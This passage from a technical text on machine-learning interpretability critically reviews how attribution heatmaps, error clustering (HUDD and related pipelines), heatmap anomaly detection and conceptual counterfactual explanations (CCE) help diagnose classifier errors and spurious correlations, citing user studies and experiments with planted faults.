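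Attributions thus passed one of the four tests fairly clearly, the one in which the cause occupied a visible part of the image. Adebayo writes in his thesis that existing explanations offer no direct way to fix an error, even when they help find it.

### What people make of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the classifier predicted, and heatmaps from one of three methods (the gradient map, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image). They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

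The testers rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the one with reset weights and the one given unfamiliar breeds. In each case, their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap.

The classifier that relied on backgrounds was the real test of the maps, and testers were unsure about it. Their median ratings were 2 with the gradient map, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most testers said the map failed to highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some of them still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues point out that testers' reliance on predictions may be specific to dogs, since people without medical training couldn't check an X-ray diagnosis by eye.

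Heatmaps can even make people worse at understanding an error. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 online workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some of them also saw five heatmaps made with three methods. These workers should have guessed better if the maps explained the errors, but they guessed worse.

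In the first experiment, the workers guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 73 per cent of the time with them. Most of them took part in both conditions, and the two conditions used different photographs, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter version in which separate groups saw the same 200 new photographs. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63 per cent compared with 73 per cent without them.

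The losses were concentrated in two kinds of error. When the classifier had confused similar-looking things, accuracy in the stricter experiment dropped from 84 to 66 per cent. When it seemed to have inferred an object from its surroundings, such as a shower curtain from a bathroom, accuracy dropped from 59 to 41 per cent, though only 18 photographs were of this kind. The maps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had identified another object in the scene or used only part of the right one, but these differences could have been due to chance.

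The study's design probably exaggerates how much the heatmaps hurt workers' performance. The four false options were chosen at random from ImageNet's thousand labels, so a worker could do well by picking the option that best matched the picture, and five heatmaps on one page may have distracted workers from doing this. The result is still evidence against the idea that heatmaps explain errors to untrained viewers, because if they did, workers who saw them should have done no worse than workers who didn't.

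Highlighting important words in a text has similar problems. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) trained a good and a poor classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews. They showed people two copies of the same review, each highlighting the words or phrases most important to one of the classifiers, and asked which classifier was more reasonable. A confident right answer scored 1 and a confident wrong answer scored −1. The best of seven explanation methods averaged 0.07, which was not significantly better than highlighting words at random.

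They repeated the test with abstracts of scientific papers, where the poor classifier was trained on only one narrow subfield of each subject. Two methods helped people somewhat when both classifiers were right, with scores of 0.24 and 0.22. When both were wrong, no method scored above 0.03, although a diagnosis is meant to explain wrong predictions. When two explanations had about equally good content, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted passages.

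One of their other tasks went better. People who saw only the three words that LIME ranked highest could usually tell which class the classifier had chosen, even when it was the wrong one. The average score for wrong predictions was 0.64, while random words or phrases scored 0.25 at most. This suggests that attributions can carry information about a confident wrong prediction. But knowing which words pushed a review towards "negative" is easier than knowing whether the classifier should have relied on them.

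These studies show that human judgment is a weak test of explanations. People may miss a defect because the heatmap is uninformative or because they misread it, and they may approve of a heatmap only because it matches their expectations. Yet researchers still diagnose errors by reading attributions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments on news sites. On 4,000 test comments, it raised 118 false alarms and missed 120 toxic comments. They applied SHAP and integrated gradients to selected examples and concluded that the classifier raises false alarms because it relies too heavily on single trigger words, such as political terms, and that it misses toxicity when it is indirect. Both conclusions are plausible, but SHAP concentrated importance on a few words while integrated gradients spread it widely, and the true cause of the errors was not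 known, so there was no way to tell which method was right. Replacing the suspected words and rerunning the classifier would have been a direct test.

### Defects that nobody is looking for

In the experiments with planted backgrounds, the researchers knew what a suspicious heatmap would look like, but an engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a second study around this difference, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs and hand X-rays, which doctors read to estimate how mature a child's bones are. In each set, they added a signal (a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

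They then checked that the networks had learned the signal. If adding the signal $c$ to an image $x$ gives $x + c$, and $j$ is the class that carried it in training, the spurious score is

$$P\big(\text{the network predicts } j \text{ for } x + c \;\big|\; \text{it does not predict } j \text{ for } x\big)$$

A network counted as defective if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The score measures the effect of an intervention, so a defective network makes errors because of the signal.

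Having both kinds of network made three comparisons possible. The table gives SSIM scores for the text tag on hand X-rays. The first two columns show how similar each network's heatmap is to a map that highlights only the tag, using images with the tag. The last column shows how similar the two networks' heatmaps are to each other, using images without the tag.

| Method | Defective network, match with the tag | Normal network, match with the tag | Untagged images, defective against normal |
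|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column confirms the earlier finding that attributions highlight a cause that is visible in the image. The second column shows how often this would raise a false alarm, since the maps also highlighted the tag for a network that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71), so it would be useless for telling them apart. Clark and colleagues found the same weakness with their watermark experiment in 2026.

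The last column represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The figures support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two networks look very similar. The figures for the other methods are harder to interpret. By the study's rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The study doesn't compare two normal networks from separate training runs, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the defect. Even so, an engineer with a single network has no second map to compare, and nothing in an untagged image would point her to the tag.

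None of the attribution methods detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV, the concept method, detected the tag and the stripes if someone tested for them by name, but it also missed the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, its scores did not differ significantly between the defective and normal networks. Rankings of influential training examples had a similar limitation, because the tagged examples ranked highest only if the person chose a tagged image to explain.

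Much of the diagnosis therefore depends on knowing what to look for, because that determines which images the engineer examines, which class score they explain and which concepts they test. In the invented hospital, someone who explained the model's predictions for a hundred outpatient X-rays would never see the "P".

A study tested this directly with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and a random half were warned about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating of the defective classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential training examples, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Some of that doubt was not specific to the defect, since people who saw influential examples also gave the normal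 classifier a 3. With the warning, only the TCAV group rejected the defective classifier, with a median of 2.

### Evidence in the maps that people miss

Explanations may contain information that human readers miss. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the network being explained relies on a spurious signal. The classifier's accuracy measures how much the explanations reveal about that reliance. An accuracy of 0.5 means that they contain nothing the classifier can use, and explanations made of pure noise scored about 0.5.

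They trained networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't. They then trained the reader on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30, computed on new images.

On one collection of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the reader identified the defective networks from integrated-gradients heatmaps with an accuracy of 1.00 for the square, 0.996 for the stripe and 0.987 for the noise. It did almost as well on images without the signal from classes that the signal had never marked. According to Cardozo and colleagues, those heatmaps contain nothing obvious that a person could use. On a second collection, of flat shapes, accuracy was lower, at 0.72 to 0.83 overall and 0.59 to 0.69 for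 signal-free images from unrelated classes.

This contradicts the broader interpretation of Adebayo and colleagues' results, that attributions hold no trace of a defect unless the image contains it, but is compatible with the narrower interpretation that people can't find the trace. The reader might also have detected something other than reliance, such as a side effect of training on altered images, which would still be useful for screening.

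However, the reader had a large advantage over an engineer because it had learned from 140 networks with known defects and was tested on the same signal it was trained on. To use it on the "P", the hospital would have to train dozens of classifiers that rely on the marker and dozens that don't, which it would only do if it already suspected the marker. A reader for unknown defects would have to recognise signals that were absent from its training. For example, it would have to detect that a network relies on scanner grain after learning only from networks that rely on squares and stripes.

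## Can software read the heatmaps in place of a person?

Cardozo and colleagues' reader needed heatmaps from 140 networks with known histories before it could assess a new network. A program doesn't need those other networks if it compares the heatmaps of a single network's errors with one another. Suppose the invented hospital's classifier has misdiagnosed 70 healthy people. Forty were on the ward, and their heatmaps light up in the corner with the "P". The other 30 were outpatients with old scars in the upper lung, and their heatmaps light up there. Software that groups similar heatmaps would separate the two causes, even though it can't recognize a marker or a scar.

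The method assumes that errors with the same cause have similar heatmaps and that errors with different causes have different ones. Neither assumption always holds. For example, wrong training labels barely changed the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, so grouping heatmaps is unlikely to reveal wrong labels.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced this kind of grouping in 2019 as spectral relevance analysis. *Automated Processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence Outputs in Deep Learning Models* (Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as clustering the heatmaps of training images to separate a classifier's different strategies. The clusters can expose strategies that give the right answer through a spurious correlation. Since a classifier usually gets most of its training images right, this could reveal a shortcut before it causes errors in use. An expert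 still has to look at the clusters and decide which show a defect.

### How HUDD groups errors

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, clustered errors on test images. They built their tool, HUDD, with IEE, which makes car sensors, including systems that monitor where the driver is looking. Safety standards require such companies to identify situations where a system might be unsafe, so a list of the causes of errors is useful even if nobody retrains the network.

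HUDD computes its heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed, so that neuron $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z_{ik}}\, R_k$$

In a linear layer, the contribution $z_{jk}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ times the weight of its connection to $k$, counting only positive weights. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, the two neurons below it receive relevances of 4 and 2. Counting only positive weights may be a weakness, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps built mainly from positive contributions can be almost unaffected by a network's upper layers.

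Most methods keep only the values for the pixels, but HUDD keeps the values for every layer. Two pixel heatmaps can look different just because an eye is further to the left in one photograph. The inner layers are less sensitive to such details and to the background.

For each layer, HUDD rescales the relevance values to run from 0 to 1 and computes the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the heatmaps of every pair of errors. It then applies hierarchical clustering, which starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the variation within clusters when combined. It stops at the number of clusters beyond which adding more would barely reduce that variation.

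This produces one set of clusters per layer, and HUDD keeps the set with the lowest value of

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j\,\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clusters, $d_j$ is the average distance between two images in cluster $j$, and $|C_j|/|C|$ is that cluster's share of the errors. The sum is already a weighted average, so dividing it by $n$ favours layers with many clusters. A layer with 20 clusters and an average distance of 2 scores 0.1, while a layer with 10 clusters and an average distance of 1.5 scores 0.15. HUDD would choose the first layer even though its clusters are looser.

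An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common. One of the networks sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. In two of its clusters, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In another, the driver was looking straight ahead, a direction the network had no label for. It labelled some of these images "top centre" and others "top left", so HUDD had grouped different wrong answers that had the same cause. More training images wouldn't fix this error, because the network needs a ninth label.

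HUDD also selects new training images for causes that more data can fix. The engineers collect new images, and the program assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar error, starting with the closest matches. It stops adding images to a cluster when there are about three new images for every ten errors. The engineers label the selected images, and HUDD duplicates some at random until every cluster is the same size, so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones. It then retrains the network on the original data and the new images.

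### Do the clusters match causes?

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images to detect gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose and the position of facial landmarks, such as points along the nose. The other two used photographs to recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses. HUDD produced between 14 and 20 clusters for five networks and 71 for the landmark network, where it clustered the errors for each part of the face separately. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster would see between 1.5 and 23 per cent of the errors.

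Fahmy and colleagues could check the clusters of simulated images because the simulator records each image's settings, such as the angle of the head. They listed in advance the values at which they expected errors, including the borders between two gaze directions. A cluster counted as matching a plausible cause if one of the listed settings varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all errors, and its average in the cluster was close to a listed value. By this standard, 13 of 15 clusters matched for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for closed eyes. They left out the landmarks because they couldn't say in advance which values were risky.

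A cluster with little variation in gaze angle would pass this test half the time if its average angle were random. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average counted as close if it was within 11.25 degrees of a border, so half of all possible angles qualify.

The test also doesn't establish that the matched setting caused the errors. With a simulator, the researchers could easily have checked this by rendering the same eye with its gaze ten degrees further from the border and seeing whether the error disappeared.

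Retraining provides some evidence from an intervention. For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network on randomly selected new images, with the same number of images to label. They used either all of the selected images or only those the network got wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the better of the two random methods in the last column.

| Network | Before retraining | After HUDD | After random selection |
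|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Closed eyes | 88.0 | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| Head pose | 44.1 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| Traffic signs | 81.7 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |

HUDD always did better than random selection, but only by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Random selection works much like a control here, because it adds images without diagnosing the errors. It accounts for most of the improvement in every network except the one for gaze, so those networks mainly needed more images.

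Even the small advantage may overstate HUDD's benefit. Unlike random selection, HUDD chose new images for their similarity to errors in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on the same test set. A separate set of test images would have shown whether the advantage carries over to new drivers. The retraining also targeted all the clusters at once, so it couldn't confirm the cause of any particular cluster.

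### Ninety-nine pipelines and nine planted faults

The same research group later ran a stricter test in which they planted the causes of the errors. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them so that it failed. They used nine alterations, though not all of them for every network. Noise, blur, darkness and a change of scale affected the whole image. The other five alterations added a hand, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses or an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine on the back seat of a car. The six networks were HUDD's networks for gaze, closed eyes and head pose, and three new ones that detected unattended children, predicted steering angles or located other cars.

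They compared 99 pipelines. Each pipeline described images as lists of numbers, usually shortened the lists, and then clustered the images. Some pipelines took the numbers from heatmaps. Others used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, or the internal values of a general-purpose network trained on ImageNet.

Two measures, purity and coverage, determined the ranking. A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common planted fault. Coverage is the share of planted faults that appear in 90 per cent or more of the images in at least one cluster.

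The pipeline that Attaoui and colleagues recommend had an average purity of 94.3 per cent and covered 96.7 per cent of the faults. It describes each image with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, then reduces the description to two numbers with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together. Finally, DBSCAN groups images in dense regions and treats isolated ones as noise. Two similar pipelines scored slightly higher on one measure or the other, but this one handled rare faults better overall. It covered 85 per cent of the faults that each made up less than 18 per cent of the failing images. No pipeline did well on faults that made up less than 5 per cent, which could include some of the most dangerous ones.

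The recommended pipeline doesn't use heatmaps. It uses only the list of failed images from the network under diagnosis, so its clusters contain images with similar VGG-16 features. The network can fail on similar images for different reasons. On the invented ward, every X-ray has both the "P" and the scanner's grain, and clustering the images by appearance can't show which of the two the classifier relies on.

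In this comparison, pipelines that used heatmaps or autoencoders had a median purity of 65 per cent, against 80 per cent for those that used general-purpose networks without further training. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps can't capture a fault that affects every pixel. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has one on the eyes, the network may respond to different places in each, so the images end up in different clusters even though blur caused both errors.

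That explanation also limits what the comparison shows about heatmaps. Of the 29 pairings of a fault with a network, 24 involved alterations of the whole image. The test therefore provides little evidence about local causes, such as a letter in the corner, for which heatmaps should be better suited. Attaoui and colleagues also tested errors that the networks had made on unaltered images, using the simulator's settings to guess the causes. On the three networks where this was possible, HUDD's heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN gave the purest clusters, at 92 per cent compared with 87 per cent for the recommended pipeline, but covered 91 per cent of the presumed causes compared with 100 per cent.

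Even when clusters are pure, an engineer has to recognise that several of them show the same fault. The recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 faults it covered, or about six per fault. A pipeline with the older K-means algorithm produced only 19 clusters, but it covered just 17 faults. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that their recommended pipeline saves 91 per cent of the work of inspecting every failing image. The estimate assumes that an engineer can inspect a whole cluster, shown as an animation, as quickly as a single image.

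### Flagging unusual heatmaps

Clustering only the errors has another weakness, because a feature shared by all the images in a cluster may be just as common among correctly classified images. Floreale and colleagues compare the two groups directly. Their program learns what heatmaps usually look like when a classifier is right, then flags new images whose heatmaps look different.

They used drone photographs of power-line insulators, which consist of stacked shells. The dataset contains 13,336 images of healthy shells, 2,564 of shells with flashover damage (burns from an electric arc across the surface) and 1,204 of broken ones. Two standard networks learned to tell the three classes apart, and both were right about 91 per cent of the time. GradCAM then produced a heatmap for the class the network predicted.

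The detector, called Deep SAD, is another neural network. It turns a heatmap $y$ into ten numbers, $\phi(y)$, which can be treated as a point in space. Training pulls the heatmaps of correct predictions towards a fixed centre $c$ and pushes those of errors away from it by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}} \|\phi(y)-c\|^2 \;+\; \eta\sum_{\text{errors}} \frac{1}{\|\phi(y)-c\|^2}\right]$$

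where $N$ is the number of heatmaps. Floreale and colleagues set $\eta$ to 10 to give the errors more weight, because there were few of them. They trained a separate detector for each kind of damage, since normal heatmaps for a broken shell differ from normal heatmaps for a burnt one. If a new heatmap lies further from the centre than a chosen threshold, the program sends the image to a person.

The method treats every error in the development data as anomalous, so nobody has to label the heatmaps by hand. It is called semi-supervised because it leaves the correct predictions unlabelled, since some of them may be right for the wrong reason. It needs the true class of every image used to build the detector, but not of the new images that the detector screens.

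On average, the program flagged 15 per cent of the images that the networks had classified as damaged. If a person corrected every error among the flagged images, accuracy on the images classified as damaged would rise by about 8 percentage points. Between 48 and 64 per cent of the flagged images were real errors, depending on the network and the type of damage, but the program caught only 24 to 44 per cent of all errors. Floreale and colleagues chose a strict threshold to limit the number of reviews. In one test with 49 images classified as flashover, 16 of them wrongly, the strict threshold flagged three images, all of them errors. A looser threshold caught ten errors but also raised ten false alarms.

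The results varied widely between the five parts of the data. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, and has a maximum of 1. The detectors averaged between 0.36 and 0.50, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The comparison method, which flagged an image if its heatmap predicted poorly how the output would change when parts of the image were masked, averaged between 0.22 and 0.44. The detectors scored higher in all four comparisons, but the lead was often much smaller than the variation. Their clearest advantage was for one network's flashover predictions, where the comparison method flagged 92 per cent of the images and saved almost no work.

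In one flagged image, the network had correctly recognised flashover damage, but the heatmap highlighted an identification tag printed on the shell. Checking accuracy alone would never have revealed this shortcut. In another case, the network misclassified a healthy shell with a stain that looked like a burn. The heatmap highlighted the stain just as it would highlight real damage, so the detector classified the heatmap as normal.

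The second case points to a more serious problem, which is that the detector learns what is normal from the classifier's own correct predictions. It flagged the identification tag because relying on tags was unusual. In the invented hospital, most of the correctly diagnosed pneumonia patients have the "P" on their X-rays, so a bright corner would be the normal pattern. The healthy patient's heatmap would match that pattern, and the program would not flag her. The method is therefore better at finding rare shortcuts than ones the classifier uses all the time.

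The evaluation also covered only images that the networks had classified as damaged, so it doesn't show whether the detector could find damaged shells that a network had misclassified as healthy. That mistake may be the more dangerous one for a power company.

### Who names the cause?

HUDD's first step produces numbered clusters of images, though Fahmy and colleagues describe it as fully automatic identification of root causes. In the later comparison, Attaoui and colleagues state more accurately that engineers determine the root causes by inspecting the clusters. The detector for insulators gives even less detail. It only separates unusual heatmaps from normal ones, and a person has to work out whether the reason is a reflection, a tag or a badly cropped photograph.

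Attaoui and colleagues cite an earlier user study by their group in which people correctly identified the cause from five random images per cluster. This suggests that people can quickly name the cause of a pure cluster, but the cause they name is still a hypothesis. Two of HUDD's clusters for head pose contained faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the teeth confused the network because they stand out in grey images. That is plausible, but someone would have to darken the teeth and run the network again to confirm it.

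The group has also tried to automate the naming. Its tool SEDE derives expressions that use the simulator's parameters to describe what the failing images have in common. One might be that the head is turned more than a certain number of degrees to the left. Such a rule is easier to test than an engineer's description, because the simulator can produce new images that satisfy it and others that narrowly don't, and a program can compare the error rates.

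However, a rule can only use properties that the simulator records, and HUDD's results include causes that it doesn't record. No parameter described the white teeth. Six of the 14 clusters for closed eyes also matched no listed cause, and engineers who looked at them saw narrow, almond-shaped eyes or pupils partly hidden by the eyelid. The simulator had no setting for eye shape, and the researchers could not define a measure for the hidden pupils from its existing settings. Other causes depend on several settings at once. For example, a shadow that changes the apparent shape of the nose depends on both the light and the angle of the head.

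Attaoui and colleagues tried to assign the errors on unaltered images to risky parameter values. They could place 4,937 of the 5,371 gaze errors, but only 865 of 1,580 for head pose and 283 of 506 for closed eyes. They couldn't attempt it for the network that detects unattended children, because its simulated images came without the detailed settings. Photographs have no such settings, so a program needs another source of descriptions to name the causes of errors in them.

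## Can an error be explained by the change that would correct it?

One such source is a bank of named concepts, such as snow or blur, each with example images. Software can look for these concepts inside the network being diagnosed and search for the smallest change in them that would have produced the right label. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "the network would have recognised the dog if the picture had contained snow".

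The change that would correct an error explains it better than a feature attribution does, because it describes what separates the wrong answer from the right one. It can also involve something absent from the input, such as snow missing from a photograph, which a heatmap cannot highlight.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) turned this idea into a method, CCE, in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. CCE edits the network's internal representation of an image instead of the pixels, and it needs neither the original training data nor retraining. It works on ordinary trained networks, whereas developers have to train concept bottleneck models to predict named concepts before the label.

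### Turning a concept into a direction

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which defines a point in a high-dimensional space. Let $b(x)$ be that point for image $x$ at a chosen layer. To locate stripes in this space, a researcher runs images with and without stripes through the network up to that layer, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of points. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped images. These vectors come from TCAV, the concept method that missed the blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

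If $c_i$ is the vector for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\phi_i$ is the linear classifier's offset, then the image's margin for that concept is

$$d_i(x) = c_i \cdot b(x) + \phi_i$$

A positive margin means that the concept seems to be present, and a larger one means that there is more of it.

Abid and colleagues assembled a bank of 170 concepts that included objects (a mirror), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blur). For each concept, they normally used 100 images with it and 100 without it. They dropped two concepts that fell below 70 per cent accuracy on held-out images. That check shows that the layer contains information about a concept, but not that the rest of the network uses that information.

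### Searching for the correcting change

Let $t$ be the part of the network above the chosen layer, so that $t(b(x))$ is the normal output. CCE adds a weighted sum of concept vectors to $b(x)$ and looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha\|w\|_1 + \beta\|w\|_2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network's probability for the true label $y$ rises. The other two terms penalise large weights. The first of these penalties also tends to set small weights to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The vector $\tilde{c}_i$ is $c_i$ multiplied by $d_i^{\max}$, the largest margin among the examples, which puts the concepts on a common scale. A positive weight means adding the concept would help correct the error, and a negative weight means removing it would.

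Without further limits, the search could add snow to a picture that is already full of it. CCE therefore doesn't allow a positive weight for a concept that is present or a negative weight for one that is absent. It also keeps each margin within the range of the examples. For a concept that is absent, this gives

$$0 \leq w_i \leq \frac{d_i^{\max} - d_i(x)}{d_i^{\max}}$$

The search uses projected gradient descent. At each step, the program makes the small change in the weights that lowers the objective fastest, then moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. It repeats this until the weights settle, which takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on a single processor.

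Suppose the invented hospital uses a bank with two concepts, the "P" marker and a chest drain. The healthy patient's X-ray has the marker (margin 1) but no drain (margin −1), and the margins in the examples run from −2 to 2 for both concepts. Suppose also that the network treats a drain as even stronger evidence of pneumonia than the marker. After an edit, its score for pneumonia exceeds its score for "healthy" by

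$$3 + 4w_{\text{marker}} + 6w_{\text{drain}}$$

With both weights at zero, the difference is 3, which corresponds to a 95 per cent probability of pneumonia.

Abid and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. With these values and without the limits, the search gives the marker a weight of 0 and the drain a weight of about −1.2, because removing the drain has more effect for the same penalty. This corrects the label but attributes the error to a drain that the patient doesn't have.

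With the limits, a first step of size 0.01 moves the marker's weight to −0.038 and the drain's to −0.057, and the program resets the drain's weight to 0. The marker's weight keeps falling until it reaches its limit of $(-2-1)/2 = -1.5$. The difference is then −3, the probability of pneumonia is 5 per cent, and the explanation correctly names the marker.

Abid and colleagues show the same effect in a network trained on pictures in which dogs appeared only near water or on beds. A simpler version of CCE, which tries each concept separately and has no limits, suggested adding water to a misclassified picture that already contained water. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

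### Recovering planted correlations

CCE was tested against known causes of error on 20 networks trained to tell cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants apart. In each training set, one animal always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs with snow. The networks came to rely on these associations to different degrees. The network trained on dogs in snow recognised 76 per cent of dogs in snow but only 12 per cent of dogs elsewhere, while the one trained on elephants near buildings recognised 82 per cent of elephants near buildings and 72 per cent elsewhere.

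Abid and colleagues then ran CCE on 50 misclassified images per network, all showing the animal without its companion. The planted concept was among the top three suggestions for 95 per cent of the images on average, compared with 2 per cent for random choice. The simpler version reached 91 per cent. CoCoX, an earlier method that also explains predictions by concepts that would change them, reached 73 per cent. Its published code didn't include the algorithm, so they wrote their own version and chose the settings, which may have put CoCoX at a disadvantage.

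A control network, trained on the same animals without planted companions, shows how specific the suggestions are. For 17 of the 20 pairings, CCE never placed the companion in its top three for the control. But it suggested water for 66 per cent of the bird images and horses for 50 per cent of one set of dog images. The control may have learned weaker versions of these associations, or the suggestions may be false alarms. Either way, a suggestion of water for the planted network is weaker evidence than the 96 per cent success rate for that pairing suggests.

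The 95 per cent is also weaker evidence than a thousand independent successes would be. The researchers trained only the final layer of each network and applied CCE to the layer just below it. Because the final layer is linear, adding a given amount of snow changes the scores by the same amounts for every image. The 50 images for each network therefore mostly repeat the same test, and the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,000. Training only the final layer also makes the planted correlation easier for CCE to find, since it can only be in the layer that CCE examines. If the researchers had trained the whole network, the shortcut might have taken a form that no concept vector in the bank matched.

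CCE still found the planted concept in most of the scenarios when only about 20 per cent of the training images of the animal included the companion. The researchers also took 25 photographs of green apples and gradually turned them grey, changing nothing else, so the loss of colour had to be the cause of any errors. As the network became less confident that the apples were Granny Smiths, the weight CCE placed on greenness rose.

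All of these tests used a bank that contained the right answer. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from the bank and repeated the main experiment, CCE gave the following suggestions for five of the pairings:

| Planted companion | Top five suggestions without it |
|---|---|
| Dogs with beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs with cars | Bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
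| Dogs with snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Cats with mirrors | Inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |
| Elephants with buildings | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues say that the suggestions hint at the missing concept in almost all of the scenarios. That is fair for beds and cars, but hardly anyone would guess "buildings" from "horse", "cow" and "pedestal". Some concept always ranks first, so the ranking alone doesn't show when the real cause is missing from the bank. A person might still guess "snow" from "mountain", but a program that acted on the first suggestion would collect photographs of dogs without mountains, many of which could contain snow.

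### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

The medical tests used real datasets with gaps that nobody had created on purpose. In one test, a network chose among 114 skin conditions and was right 20 per cent of the time. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and 24 of dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most.

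This fits the imbalance in the data but doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the errors. A network that is wrong four times out of five would probably have misclassified many of these images even if the skin had been light. It would help to test CCE on a condition with plenty of dark-skinned patients in the training data. If CCE also suggested removing dark skin there, the suggestion would reflect something other than the missing images. The suggested change isn't a repair either, since nobody can apply it to a patient, so a person has to infer that the training set needs more photographs of dark skin.

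In the other test, a network had learned to detect collapsed lungs from the NIH's X-rays, which are all taken from the front or back. Its AUC fell from 0.903 on NIH images to 0.779 on images from Stanford, where some X-rays show the patient from the side. Abid and colleagues randomly picked 150 misclassified side views, and for all of them "lateral view" was the concept whose removal would help most.

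The perfect score on 150 errors may amount to a single observation. If the concept vectors belong to the layer just below a linear output, as in the animal experiment, removing the side view shifts every prediction in the same direction. It could then correct missed cases or false alarms, but not both, so all 150 errors would have to be of the same kind. The result would mean that side views push this network's score too far in one direction. That is useful to know, but comparing the network's error rates on side and frontal views would also have exposed the problem. Because the sample contained only side views, it can't show how often CCE would attribute an error to the angle when it had another cause.

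A dermatologist judged CCE's explanations of the skin images plausible, and the X-ray result matched a cardiologist's expectations. This helps to rule out explanations that make no medical sense and confirms that the concepts have names doctors recognise. But it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the network. A dermatologist knows that a blurred photograph is hard to diagnose, but not whether blur caused this network's mistake. Blurring photographs that the network had classified correctly would have tested that.

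CCE sometimes also named concepts such as "water" or "ashcan" for the skin photographs. Abid and colleagues suggest that these vectors resemble some relevant skin texture and that a user can easily discard them. This leaves part of the interpretation to a person, which is risky because the person might discard the real cause. The pink background in the only training picture of Tony Blair, for example, caused an error but would have looked just as irrelevant.

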